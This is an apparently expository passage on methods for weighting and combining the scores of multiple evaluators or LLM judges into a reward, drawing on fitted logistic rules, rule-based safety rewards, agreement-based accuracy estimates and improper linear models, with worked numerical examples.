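Preference data usually records which of two answers a person chose. To fit weights to such choices, take the logistic formula for training a reward model and put a weighted sum in place of the reward model's score. The probability that a person prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ is then

$$p(a \succ b) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k s_k(a) - \sum_k w_k s_k(b)\Big) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k d_k\Big), \qquad d_k = s_k(a) - s_k(b).$$

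Inverting the logistic function shows what a weight means here:

$$\ln \frac{p}{1-p} = \sum_k w_k d_k.$$

Each one-point increase in $a$'s lead on evaluator $k$ adds $w_k$ to the log-odds that people prefer $a$. With a weight of 2, a lead of 0.5 on that evaluator alone raises the probability from 50% to 73%.

The fitting procedure looks for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. If $d_{ik}$ is the chosen answer's lead over the rejected one on evaluator $k$ in pair $i$, it minimizes

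$$L(w) = -\sum_i \ln \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k d_{ik}\Big).$$

Differentiating shows that each pair changes $w_k$ by an amount proportional to $(1 - p_i)\, d_{ik}$, where $p_i$ is the probability that the current weights give to the person's choice. Pairs that the rule already predicts correctly with high confidence therefore have little influence.

The earlier example of P and Q shows how a person's preference for Q changes the weights. With weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, P leads by 0.07, so the rule gives Q a probability of 0.483. Q's leads on accuracy, harmlessness and clarity are −0.2, 0.6 and −0.3. One step of size 1 multiplies these leads by 0.517 (1 − 0.483) and adds the results to the weights, which become about 0.40, 0.51 and 0.15. Q now leads by 0.18, and its probability rises to 0.546. A real fit repeats this over thousands of pairs. Go and colleagues obtained the coefficients in the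 Java example from a logistic fit of this kind.

Fitted weights need not add up to 1, and they are larger overall when raters' choices are more predictable. Weights of 5, 2 and 3 rank answers the same way as 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, but they give P a 67% chance of beating Q instead of 52%. If some weighted sum matched every choice in the data, the fitting procedure would keep increasing the weights without limit, so developers add a penalty on large weights.

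When people have rated each answer on a scale, a developer can use ordinary regression instead and minimize $\sum_i (y_i - c - \sum_k w_k s_{ik})^2$, where $y_i$ is the rating and $c$ is a constant. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a case where the right weights were nearly known in advance. Teaching assistants had graded students' answers to four questions against rubrics, and the data contained the verdict on each criterion and the final score, but not the points per criterion. Regression recovered values close to 1 or 2 points, in line with the rubric's design. The weighted sum explained at least 98.5% of the variation in scores for three questions, but only 54.2% for the fourth. One reason was that the assistants had graded 13 students' answers as a whole, giving them full marks while marking every criterion as unmet. A poor fit can therefore show that people weren't using a weighted sum.

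Ratings show how much better one answer is than another, and a rule fitted to them can predict an absolute level, which a gate needs. But ratings also depend on how each rater uses the scale. If a strict rater gives two answers 2 and 3 and a generous rater gives them 4 and 5, a regression has to fit conflicting targets, while a pairwise fit gets the same choice from both raters. A pairwise fit also cancels out anything that affects both answers equally, such as a difficult prompt, but the resulting rule doesn't show whether either answer is acceptable.

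Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative LLM Judges*, used both kinds of fit to correct the scores of an existing prompted judge. The judge writes a rationale and gives a score $b$. Its own language model turns the rationale into an embedding $\phi$, a long list of numbers that represents the text, and regression predicts the human rating as

$$\hat{y} = \theta^\top \phi + \beta b + c.$$

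Setting $\theta$ and $c$ to zero and $\beta$ to 1 returns the judge's original score, so that score is always a possible fit. The researchers tried the regression with two small judges, including Prometheus, a model specialized for evaluation. On human ratings of summaries, it reduced Prometheus's mean squared error from 6.35 to 2.63. Even 86 human ratings gave an improvement.

The correlation with the human ratings, however, stayed at 0.32, and rank agreement fell from 0.27 to 0.21. Regression had mainly corrected how the judge used the scale, which doesn't help a developer choose the better of two answers. Pairwise fits gave mixed results on that task. When one answer was good and the other fluent but flawed, a pairwise fit raised the accuracy of a judge based on Llama-3.1-8B from 61.5% to 80.0%. On another dataset, the same fit reached 63.5%, while the unmodified judge reached 71.0% when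 asked to compare the two answers directly.

In the resulting rule, a person can interpret $\beta$, the weight on the judge's score, but not the coefficients on the embedding, which for a model of this size has thousands of unnamed entries, each with its own coefficient. Sahoo and colleagues say their approach preserves interpretability. The written rationale does remain available, but a reader can't tell which of its sentences raised the prediction.

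All these fits assume that the labels represent what the developer wants and that future answers will resemble the labelled ones. A fit reproduces the raters' mistakes along with their values. The weights can also be unstable when evaluators are correlated, even if the predictions are good.

### Weights fitted to a written policy

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) reports that when annotators for OpenAI ranked replies to messages about self-harm, some favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped people elsewhere. The researchers decided to fit the weights to a written policy instead of to annotators' rankings. Their largest models were about the size of GPT-4, so the results are dated, but few accounts show every step of fitting a readable rule so fully.

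The policy covered erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. For each kind of request, it required one of three responses: comply, refuse briefly, or decline with empathy. The researchers broke these requirements down into 21 yes/no propositions, such as "contains a short apology", "contains judgemental language" and "contains disallowed content". A language model graded each proposition, and its probability of answering "yes" became the score. The researchers labelled 518 answers by hand to tune the grader's instructions. The largest grader's average accuracy was about 93.6%.

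The propositions also define five classes of answer, from "ideal" to "disallowed". Multiplying the relevant probabilities gives a score for each class. Depending on the prescribed response, the rule therefore has between 18 and 23 inputs $\phi_i$. It adds their weighted sum to the score of a reward model trained only on helpfulness:

$$R_{\text{tot}} = R_{\text{rm}} + \sum_i w_i \phi_i.$$

To fit the weights, the researchers had a model write four answers to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that the assistant should refuse, these might be a perfect refusal, two refusals with faults such as judgemental language, and an answer with the forbidden content. Since the policy determines how such answers rank, nobody had to compare them. The procedure then minimized a hinge loss, which for each pair of answers is

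$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(\text{worse}) - R_{\text{tot}}(\text{better})\big).$$

Suppose the reward model gives 2.0 to an answer containing malware and 1.0 to a polite refusal. Without the rule, the loss is 2. If the weighted sum adds 0.5 to the refusal and subtracts 1.5 from the malware, the totals become 1.5 and 0.5, and the loss is 0. Once the better answer leads by 1, the pair stops affecting the weights, whereas a logistic loss would keep falling as the lead grew.

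Because the loss includes the reward model's score, the weights are corrections to that particular reward model. If the model already gave insulting refusals very low scores, the fit could leave the weight on insults near zero, even if the policy strongly forbids them. A developer who changes the reward model should refit the rule, which takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

Before training a language model on the total reward, Mu and colleagues checked it on held-out synthetic answers, counting how often a flawed answer scored higher than the ideal one. With the largest grader, this happened in 0.28% of comparisons when the ideal answer was a brief refusal, 0.51% when it was an empathetic refusal and 1.52% when it was compliance. With the smallest grader, the rate for compliance was 32.67%. The check takes much less compute than a training run and can expose a weak evaluator or a missing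 input, but not an error in the policy itself or a kind of bad answer that nobody thought to generate. They also varied the amount of data and found that about 300 prompts per category were enough for a low error rate.

They then trained models with different rewards, and team members assessed the models' answers to 353 prompts without seeing which model had written each one. The F1 score in the table is the harmonic mean of the other two columns.

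| Reward used in training | Free of unsafe content | Free of needless refusals | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Helpfulness and human safety data | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Helpfulness data and the fitted rule | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The model trained with the rule has the highest F1, but its lead of 1.3 points over the helpfulness-only model is uncertain. The two scores have standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8, so the difference has a standard error of about 1.1 if their errors are independent. The model trained on human safety data is the safest of the three but ranks last, because its needless refusals offset its perfect safety in F1, which is itself a combination rule. A developer who cared more about avoiding harmful content could reasonably choose that model.

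Mu and colleagues also tried setting the weights by hand. They gave 1 to the class "ideal", −1 to "disallowed" and equally spaced values to the classes in between. In an automated evaluation of a medium-sized model, hand-set weights gave an F1 of 93.1, compared with 94.1 for fitted weights, but only 2.9% of the model's refusals had the ideal style. Multiplying every hand-set weight by 10 raised that figure to 67.5%, compared with 76.7% for fitted weights, while F1 hardly changed. The multiplication gives the rule more influence relative to the reward model without changing how the rule alone ranks answers. Fitting sets that balance automatically.

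Later work kept the yes/no grading but mostly stopped fitting the weights. Rubrics with separate criteria for each prompt have become a common source of training rewards. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers still mostly give the verdicts equal weight. One likely reason is that a criterion written for a single prompt offers too little data to fit a weight, whereas Mu and colleagues could reuse the same propositions across thousands of prompts.

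### Weights from accuracy

A developer with no labels for the overall result may still know, or be able to estimate, how reliable each evaluator is. Suppose several evaluators answer the same yes/no question, such as whether an answer is safe, and evaluator $k$ is right with probability $p_k$. Suppose also that yes and no are equally likely beforehand, that each evaluator is as accurate on safe answers as on unsafe ones, and that their errors are independent. By Bayes' rule, a "yes" from evaluator $k$ multiplies the odds that the answer is safe by $p_k/(1-p_k)$, and a "no" divides them by the same amount. If $v_k$ is 1 for yes and −1 for no, the logarithm of the odds is

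$$\sum_k v_k \ln \frac{p_k}{1-p_k}.$$

The best rule is a weighted vote in which each evaluator's weight is the logarithm of its odds of being right. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush published this result in 1982. The rule has the same form as the pairwise logistic fit, but its weights come from known accuracies instead of recorded choices.

With accuracies of 90%, 70% and 70%, the weights are 2.20, 0.85 and 0.85. The two smaller weights add up to about 1.7, so the weaker evaluators can never outvote the first. The weighted vote therefore always matches the first evaluator and is right 90% of the time, whereas a simple majority is right 86.8% of the time. An evaluator that guesses at random gets a weight of zero, and one that is right 30% of the time gets −0.85, because its "yes" is evidence for "no".

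A third evaluator with 70% accuracy would change the outcome, since the three would have a combined weight of 2.54 and could outvote the first evaluator when they agree. They should outvote it if their errors are independent. But if all three are copies of one model, they always agree, so they outvote the better evaluator whenever they disagree with it, and the accuracy of the combined vote falls from 90% to 70%.

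### Accuracy from agreement

The log-odds weights depend on each evaluator's accuracy, which is normally measured against labels. In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate accuracy from the evaluators' answers alone. Their method first treats the majority verdict on each item as provisionally true. It then estimates how often each evaluator errs on "yes" items and on "no" items. Using these error rates, it recalculates the probability that each item is a "yes", giving more weight to more accurate evaluators. It repeats the last two steps until the results converge.

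A simpler calculation with three evaluators shows how agreement can reveal accuracy. If evaluators $i$ and $j$ err independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

$$p_i p_j + (1-p_i)(1-p_j) = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + a_i a_j), \qquad a_k = 2p_k - 1.$$

If three evaluators have accuracies of 90%, 70% and 70%, the first agrees with each of the others on 66% of items, and the other two agree with each other on 58%. Someone who knows only these agreement rates can work out that $a_1 a_2 = a_1 a_3 = 0.32$ and $a_2 a_3 = 0.16$. Then $a_1^2 = 0.32 \times 0.32 / 0.16 = 0.64$, so $a_1 = 0.8$ and the first evaluator is right 90% of the time. The equation has a second solution, in which all three evaluators are usually wrong, and a developer has to rule it out by assumption.

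The calculation gives the wrong weights when evaluators share errors. Suppose the two weaker evaluators are still right 70% of the time but tend to make the same mistakes, so that they agree on 90% of items. The calculation then estimates their accuracy at about 95% and the best evaluator's at about 68%. Each weaker evaluator gets a weight of 2.89, and the best one gets 0.75.

*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested Dawid and Skene's method on panels of 11 to 20 language-model judges. On a dataset of toxic comments, the method was right 73.5% of the time, against 69.1% for a majority vote. On one set of preferences between answers, it was right 55.1% of the time, barely better than chance, against 70.1% for the majority. Errors shared by the judges could produce a failure this large, though the result alone doesn't prove they did.

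CARE, which the researchers first presented in 2025 in *From Many Voices to One*, tries to model the shared errors. It assumes that the judges' scores depend on true quality and also on hidden confounders, such as a common liking for long answers. The version called CARE-SVD starts from the inverse $\Theta$ of the covariance matrix of the scores, which describes how each pair of judges is related once the other judges' scores are known. It splits this matrix into two parts,

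$$\Theta \approx S - L.$$

$S$ has few nonzero entries and contains direct links between particular judges. $L$ contains the patterns that a few hidden factors produce across many judges. CARE-SVD extracts those factors, treats the strongest as quality, and weights each judge by how closely it follows that factor. CARE-Tensor, a version for yes/no judgements and preferences, estimates the typical scores for each combination of quality and confounder, then calculates the probability that an answer is good. A person can read CARE-SVD's weights, but CARE-Tensor doesn't reduce to one weight per judge.

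| Task | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 69.1% | 73.5% | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| Better of two answers (PKU-BETTER) | 70.1% | 55.1% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| Preferred Reddit replies (SHP) | 62.6% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
| Preferred summaries | 60.0% | 70.5% | 69.5% | 81.4% |

One of the two versions is the most accurate in every row, but which one varies, and CARE-SVD is much less accurate than the majority vote on the Reddit data. A developer without labels cannot be sure which version to trust. The headline 26.8% reduction in CARE-SVD's average error on UltraFeedback ratings is relative to a majority vote, and the reduction is only about 9% relative to a plain average of the scores.

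CARE-SVD's weakest assumption is that the strongest factor shared by the judges is quality. If the judges agree more about length than merit, CARE-SVD will treat length as quality and give the most weight to the judges that favour it most. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings when this seems likely, which brings back some of the labelling the method was meant to avoid.

### Weights from spread and certainty

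Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy*, look at each evaluator's scores separately. They had a language model rate about 70,000 pairs of answers on ten safety rules and calculated the entropy of the ratings for each rule. Entropy is zero if every answer gets the same rating and highest if all ratings are equally common. Rules with higher entropy were worse at identifying the answer that people preferred, with correlations of −0.84 on one dataset and −0.96 on another. The researchers' method, ENCORE, therefore gives rule $k$ a weight proportional to

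$$e^{-H_k/\tau},$$

where $H_k$ is its entropy and $\tau$, which they set to 2, controls how strongly the weights differ. On the safety questions of RewardBench, these weights reached 88.5% accuracy, compared with 85.5% for equal weights and 86.0% for a network that chose weights for each prompt. Most of the gain over equal weights came from one of the five groups of questions, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%.

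ENCORE's weighting rule is easy to read and quick to compute, but entropy measures only how varied the ratings are. For example, one rule might give every answer a 1, another might give good answers a 1 and bad answers a 0, and a third might pick at random from eleven possible ratings. If good and bad answers are equally common, the entropies are 0, 0.69 and 2.40, and ENCORE gives the rules about 50%, 35% and 15% of the weight. The constant rule gets more weight than the rule that is always right, although it can't distinguish any two answers. Li and colleagues consider constant ratings unlikely in practice and suggest that they might reflect justified confidence, but such ratings still don't help compare answers.

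The theoretical argument for ENCORE has a similar gap. It proves that a logistic fit gives almost no weight to a rule that rates good answers no higher than bad ones, then assumes that high-entropy rules are of this kind. But a rule that spreads its ratings evenly over the whole scale has high entropy and could still rank every answer correctly. Li and colleagues found the correlation with their own ten rules and rating models, so a developer with other evaluators would need some labels to check whether it still holds.

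Pan and colleagues weight each criterion by how stable the evaluator's verdict on it is. Their method asks the evaluator about each criterion in six differently worded prompts with the same meaning. If all six verdicts agree, the criterion gets full weight. If they differ, the method compares the size of the split with the errors in about 2,000 earlier judgements whose correct labels are known. The weight is the share of those judgements whose error was at least as large as the split. Pan and colleagues report higher accuracy than with equal weights on five benchmarks.

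This makes the weights depend on the answer as well as the prompt, which can have odd effects. Suppose answers A and B both meet the first of two criteria and fail the second. The judge is certain about everything except B's failure, which gets a weight of 0.2 instead of 1. After the weights are rescaled to add up to 1, A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.83. Anyone reading the verdicts would expect a tie, but B wins because the judge was less sure that it had failed the second criterion.

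## How much accuracy does an interpretable rule give up?

Sprejer and colleagues came closest to testing this directly. They gave the scores of ten judges to several combination rules, some easier to read than others, and measured how well each rule predicted the same target labels. The label for each answer was the rating of one of the fourteen simulated personas, picked at random. They fitted the learned rules to 80% of the 2,000 answers and tested every rule on the remaining 400 or so. Their measure was

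$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error}}{\text{variance of the labels}},$$

which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a rule that always predicts the average label.

| Rule | R² |
|---|---|
| Small neural network | 0.578 |
| Additive model | 0.575 |
| Linear baseline with a fitted scale | 0.544 |
| Mean of the ten judges, fixed scale | 0.498 |
| Best single judge, fixed scale | 0.353 |

The additive model's R² was only 0.003 below the network's, and a person can inspect its ten curves. Sprejer and colleagues emphasize that learning a rule improved on the best fixed rule by about 15%, but much of that gain comes from correcting the scale rather than from weighing the judges differently. The fixed mean stretches the judges' scale of 0 to 4 to the labels' scale of 0 to 10. The linear baseline instead fits a slope and an intercept, which raises R² to 0.544 but, with a positive slope, can't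 change which of two answers scores higher. Correcting the scale therefore accounts for 0.046 of the additive model's 0.077 lead over the mean. Unequal weights and curves together account for the other 0.031.

The comparison omits an obvious candidate, a regression with a separate weight for each judge. Sprejer and colleagues describe linear baselines that take either the mean or the best single judge as their only input, and the 0.544 presumably belongs to the mean. They also include a "Linear Regression" in a later test with distorted scores but don't describe its inputs. The rescaled mean is a special case of a ten-weight regression, which is itself a special case of the additive model, so the ten-weight regression would probably have scored between 0.544 and 0.575. If so, a developer who replaced the additive model's curves with straight lines would lose at most about 0.03.

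These differences are uncertain, because with 400 test answers the standard error of an R² near 0.57 is roughly 0.03. Comparing two rules on the same answers is more precise, but Sprejer and colleagues give no intervals for the differences. The 0.003 gap is no evidence that the network is better, and even the 0.031 gap may be partly due to chance. A bigger problem is that language models produced both the scores and the labels, so shared biases could raise every figure in the table, and nobody checked the rules against human ratings.

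The earlier version of the experiment that Faustino described used eight personas and partly different judges. In that version, the network reached an R² of 0.57, the additive model 0.56, and the plain mean only 0.24. The gain from learning a rule instead of taking the plain mean therefore varied a great deal between the two versions, but the network's gain over the additive model was at most 0.01 in both.

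Sprejer and colleagues also distorted the judges' scores, for example by making the judges harsher or more generous, without changing how they ranked answers. The R² of the plain mean fell by up to 40%, while the learned rules lost little accuracy and the additive model lost the least. They explain that a learned rule estimates how each judge uses the scale. This can only work if the developer fits the rule to scores with the same distortion, because a rule fitted beforehand reflects how the judge used the scale before the change.

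### Where the accuracy goes

A rule's error can come from disagreement among raters, from information that the scores leave out, or from the rule itself. To separate these, let $m(x,a)$ be the average label that all the raters would give an answer, and let $g(s)$ be the average of $m$ over all answers with the same list of scores $s$. The expected squared error of a rule $f$ then splits exactly into

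$$\underbrace{E\big[(y-m)^2\big]}_{\text{label noise}} + \underbrace{E\big[(m-g)^2\big]}_{\text{lost information}} + \underbrace{E\big[(g-f)^2\big]}_{\text{cost of the rule}}.$$

Decomposing a judgement into these particular scores loses information, which lowers accuracy. A more complex $f$ can recover only the accuracy lost through the choice of rule, because $g$ is already the best possible prediction from the scores.

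Sprejer and colleagues repeated their fit with the average of all fourteen personas' ratings as the label, which allows a rough estimate of these parts. The additive model's R² rose from 0.575 with single ratings to 0.695 with average ratings, and the network's rose to 0.690. The average therefore accounts for about 0.575 / 0.695 = 0.83 of the variation in single ratings, and the other 0.17 is disagreement among the personas. The additive model explains 0.575 of the 0.83, which leaves about 0.25 for lost information and the accuracy given up by using the rule. The network recovered 0.003 of this with single ratings and nothing with average ratings.

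A larger network trained on more than 1,600 answers might recover more accuracy. But the present evidence suggests that a developer who wants better predictions from this system should improve the judges before making the rule more complex.

The result also depends on whose ratings the rule predicts. With a separate rule fitted to each persona, R² ranged from 0.442 for the child to 0.693 for the student. Sprejer and colleagues think some personas probably rated more consistently than others. If so, a developer who saw only the child's figure might blame the additive model for inconsistent ratings.

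### Compositional preference models

Go and colleagues provided the main early evidence that a readable rule could compete with a trained reward model. Their 2023 experiments used language models that are now far out of date, but unlike Sprejer and colleagues, they fitted their rules to human choices.

A prompted language model rated each answer from 1 to 10 on thirteen features: helpfulness, specificity, understanding of the user's intent, factuality, ease of understanding, relevance, readability, detail, bias, repetition, excessive length, attention to the user's context, and attention to individual preferences. The fourteenth feature was the answer's length in tokens. Go and colleagues penalized large coefficients in the logistic fit and called the resulting rule a compositional preference model.

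The experiments used 20,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations with an AI assistant, and 20,000 from SHP, a dataset of replies to Reddit posts. GPT-3.5 rated the features in one version, and Flan-T5-XL, an open model with 3 billion parameters, rated them in another. The baseline was a standard preference model, also called a reward model, made by training Flan-T5-XL on the same pairs.

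In the comparison, a smaller language model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and each preference model picked the best one. Claude 2, a language model from Anthropic, then compared that answer with a random one from the same 16. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the picked answer won, so a preference model that picked at random would get about 0.5.

| Preference model | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, SHP | Agreement with gold model, HH-RLHF | Agreement with gold model, SHP |
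|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable rule, GPT-3.5 features | 0.810 | 0.672 | 0.997 | 0.981 |
| Readable rule, Flan-T5 features | 0.742 | 0.580 | 0.926 | 0.928 |
| Standard preference model | 0.588 | 0.564 | 0.665 | 0.057 |
| Reference model trained on more data | 0.829 | 0.619 | – | – |

On HH-RLHF, the readable rule with Flan-T5 features beat the standard model by 0.154, more than three times the standard error of the difference. On SHP, the two performed about equally. The rule with GPT-3.5 features did even better, but Go and colleagues ran it only once.

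The reference models in the last row are also opaque reward models, but their developers trained them on larger and more varied data. On HH-RLHF, the reference model did at least as well as either readable rule. The fitted rules therefore aren't more accurate than opaque models in general, but with 20,000 pairs, fitting 14 coefficients to features from a capable language model worked better than adjusting 3 billion parameters.

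The small number of coefficients also made the rule stable. Go and colleagues split the training data into halves, fitted a model to each, used one model to pick the best of $n$ answers, and checked whether the other also scored those answers highly. The scores from two readable rules stayed close even as $n$ grew, and about 500 pairs were enough, whereas those from two standard models diverged. This stability means that the weights an overseer reads are not an accident of the training sample, but the rule can still be inaccurate, since two rules can share the same mistake.

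The last two columns of the table come from an experiment in which a reference model, the "gold" model, stood in for the true preference. It labelled the training pairs, each method fitted a model to those labels, and the fitted model then picked the best of $n$ answers. As $n$ grows, the fitted model's average score for its picks always rises, but the gold model's may not. The columns give the rank correlation between these two averages across the values of $n$. On SHP, the standard model's score was almost uncorrelated with the gold score, while the readable rules' scores tracked it to much larger $n$. The figures for the GPT-3.5 rule are somewhat too favourable, because Go and colleagues tested it only up to $n = 16$ and the others up to 256.

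Most of the lead over the standard model came from asking a general language model for a rating, rather than from decomposing the judgement. When Go and colleagues ran the Flan-T5 version with a single feature, general helpfulness, it still got a win rate of 0.707. The six most important features gave 0.754 and all fourteen gave 0.742. Each figure has a standard error of 0.03 or more, so the gain from decomposition may be due to chance. Decomposition did no visible harm here, and it gave the overseer fourteen numbers to inspect.

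Someone still had to think of the fourteen features. *Dataset Featurization* (Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues, 2025) automated this step. GPT-4o compared each text in a sample with five others and proposed features that set it apart. After removing near-duplicate features, the method repeatedly added whichever feature most helped a second language model predict the wording of the texts. It produced 50 features from 1,000 preferred answers per dataset. GPT-4 then rated answers on these features, and the researchers fitted a rule as Go and colleagues had done.

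With five automatic features, the fitted rule agreed with the human choice in 63.6% of HH-RLHF pairs. Agreement rose to 65.5% with fourteen features and 68.1% with fifty, compared with 68.9% for the fourteen handmade features. On SHP, agreement was 61.9%, 65.8% and 67.9% for the same numbers of automatic features, compared with 65.9% for the handmade ones. A developer can get about the same accuracy without an expert, but may need a longer rule with more features.

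The extra accuracy also did not reliably lead to better picks. On SHP, the rule with fifty features was the most accurate but had the lowest win rate, 55%, while the rule with fourteen automatic features won 68.5% of its comparisons. Evidently, a rule can agree well with recorded choices and still do badly at picking answers.

### Weighted sums and holistic scoring

Go and colleagues compared a readable rule with a trained reward model, but a developer today is more likely to consider giving the whole rubric to a strong judge. Gunjal and colleagues compared a readable rule with that option by training the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with each kind of reward. The table gives results from the first version of their paper (July 2025). HealthBench-1k is a set of 1,000 medical prompts with clinicians' grading criteria, and GPQA Diamond is a set of hard multiple-choice science questions.

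| Rubrics from | HealthBench-1k, weighted sum | HealthBench-1k, holistic | GPQA Diamond, weighted sum | GPQA Diamond, holistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.256 | 0.311 | 0.333 | 0.386 |
| GPT-4o | 0.298 | 0.319 | 0.303 | 0.366 |

Holistic scoring beat the weighted sum in every comparison. On the medical prompts, its lead was 7% with GPT-4o's rubrics and 21% with o3-mini's, so the size of the gap depended heavily on which model wrote the rubrics. A model trained using a judge with no rubric scored 0.249 on HealthBench-1k and 0.341 on GPQA Diamond. The weighted sum beat that judge in medicine but not in science. The GPQA figures vary by 0.02 to 0.05 between runs, and Gunjal and colleagues give no such range for these medical results.

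They conclude that a judge balances the criteria for each prompt better than fixed weights do. That may be true, but holistic scoring also removes the separate yes/no verdicts. One of their rubrics, for a patient with severe acidosis, requires a recommendation of about 150 units of sodium bicarbonate in the first four hours. Answers that recommend 250 and 780 units both fail this criterion and lose the same number of points. A holistic judge can treat the second error as worse. In that case the weighted sum is less accurate because the yes/no verdicts don't record the size of the error, and no choice of weights can recover it.

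Gunjal and colleagues also tried removing the importance weights from the rubrics given to the holistic judge. The trained model scored 0.376 without the weights and 0.372 with them. (These scores are higher than those in the table because the training data differed.) The written weights made no visible difference, though the judge may have inferred the priorities without them.

Keeping the verdicts fixed gives a cleaner test of the combination rule. In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) took expert-written criteria from two benchmarks, had a language model judge each criterion, and then changed only how the scores were combined. Their basic rule was a weighted sum, with weights based on a language model's rating of each criterion's importance from 1 to 5. They also grouped the criteria into a hierarchy and combined the scores level by level. Finally, they tried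 a reweighting scheme from another rubric method, with and without the hierarchy.

With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge, the basic sum picked the better answer in 73.2% of pairs, and the alternatives scored between 72.2% and 72.6%. With Llama-3.1-405B, the basic sum scored 73.0%, the reweighted sum 73.3%, and both hierarchical rules 71.3%. No alternative beat the basic sum with both judges. The choice among these weighted combinations hardly mattered, but the experiment didn't test gates, curves or neural networks. The pairwise comparisons of Yang and colleagues improved only slightly on equal weights.

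Qian and colleagues also compared rubrics with a direct judge, which simply chose between two answers. Rubrics that a language model wrote in one go, from the prompt alone, lost to the direct judge on three of six benchmarks and beat it on the other three. On JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult pairs, they scored 58.6% against the direct judge's 63.1%. On the hard chat questions of RewardBench, they scored 64.5% against its 58.1%. The researchers' own method, which splits broad criteria into narrower ones and tests them on sample answers, beat the direct judge on all six benchmarks. Judging by the percentages, it led by only about four pairs on JudgeBench and about four on RM-Bench, but it scored 68.2% on the hard chat questions.

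Decomposing a judgement can raise or lower accuracy by several points, depending on how good the criteria are. In Qian and colleagues' experiments, both the gains and the losses were larger than any change they achieved by combining the same scores differently.

### Why simple rules often do well

Psychologists found a similar result long before language models existed. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Robyn Dawes studied weighted sums with unoptimized weights. The simplest kind, unit weighting, puts every predictor on the same scale, orients each so that higher values predict a higher outcome, and adds them. On new cases, unit weights predicted students' grades and faculty ratings of graduate students better than regression weights did, but regression was better at distinguishing neurosis from psychosis. Unit weights outperformed the average human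 judge on all of these tasks.

This works largely because useful predictors tend to rise and fall together. Suppose ten standardised scores each have a correlation of 0.5 with every other. A plain sum and a sum that gives five of the scores double weight then have a correlation of 0.995. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the two sums order only about 3% of randomly chosen pairs differently. If the scores were uncorrelated, the sums would have a correlation of 0.949 and disagree on about 10% of pairs. Go and colleagues found mostly positive correlations among their features, so changing the weights could affect the result less than the number of features suggests.

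Dawes defended simple sums only when somebody has chosen relevant predictors and knows whether a higher score on each is better. For a judge of conciseness, whether higher is better may depend on the prompt.

Economists have a related observation, known as the forecast combination puzzle. The plain average of several forecasts often beats a combination with supposedly optimal weights. James Stock and Mark Watson gave the puzzle its name in 2004, and in 2009 Jeremy Smith and Kenneth Wallis explained much of it as the result of errors in estimating the weights. If two unbiased forecasts have error variances $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ and a correlation of $\rho$ between their errors, giving the first a weight of $w$ instead of the best weight $w^*$ raises the variance of the combined error by

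$$(w - w^*)^2\,(\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2).$$

The added variance grows with the square of the weight's distance from its best value, so a small mistake in the weight adds very little. For example, suppose two evaluators' errors have standard deviations of 1 and 1.2 and a correlation of 0.5. The best weight on the first evaluator is 0.68, which gives a variance of 0.871, while equal weights give 0.910. Estimating the best weight from $n$ past cases adds about $0.871/n$ on average, so equal weights are the better choice with fewer than about 22 past cases.

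Estimating weights for $K$ forecasts from $n$ training examples increases the error variance by a fraction of roughly $(K-1)/n$. With ten judges and 1,600 training answers, the increase is only about 0.6%, so estimation error can't explain why the rescaled mean did so well in Sprejer and colleagues' experiment. Correlation among the judges is a more likely reason. But a rubric for a single prompt may have ten criteria and no labelled answers, and then equal or roughly set weights are hard to beat.

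Noisy labels are another reason an interpretable rule may give up little accuracy. Cynthia Rudin, Lesia Semenova and colleagues have argued that many prediction problems have a large "Rashomon set", the set of models whose error is nearly as low as the best model's. A large set probably contains a simple model. In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023), they describe how noise leads to large Rashomon sets. Noise makes each model's measured error vary more between samples, so complex models generalize worse. An analyst who checks candidates on held-out data therefore moves to a simpler class of models, where a larger share of the models is nearly as good as the best.

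Noise also shrinks the measured difference between two rules. Suppose one rule agrees with people's true preferences in 80% of pairs and another in 75%, and the recorded choice is wrong at random in 20% of pairs. The first rule will match the recorded choice in $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 68\%$ of pairs and the second in 65%. The gap falls from five points to three, so detecting it takes more labels.

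The five-point advantage is still there even if the test doesn't reveal it, however, and a model that trains on the better rule's scores would benefit from it. Noise can justify choosing the simple rule when the data don't show a difference between the two, but it doesn't prove that they are equally good. Sprejer and colleagues averaged their labels, which removes much of the noise. If noise had been hiding an advantage of the network, the network should have outperformed the simple rule on those labels, but it didn't.

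### Where simple rules lose accuracy

Average accuracy is a poor measure of how well a rule handles rare interactions, such as the one between clarity and harm that an additive model can't express. The labels in Faustino's data had a variance of about 7.1, calculated from the reported errors. If a rule rated one answer in 1,200 five points too high on the 0–10 scale and was otherwise unchanged, its R² would fall by about 0.003, the same as the whole gap between the additive model and the network in the later experiment. A test set of 400 answers would probably contain no such case.

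A developer who knows about such an interaction can write it into a readable rule as a gate or a pairwise term. The network has an advantage when nobody knows about the interaction, but only if there are enough examples to learn it from. For rare and serious failures, a written gate may well be more accurate than a flexible rule trained on very few examples of them.

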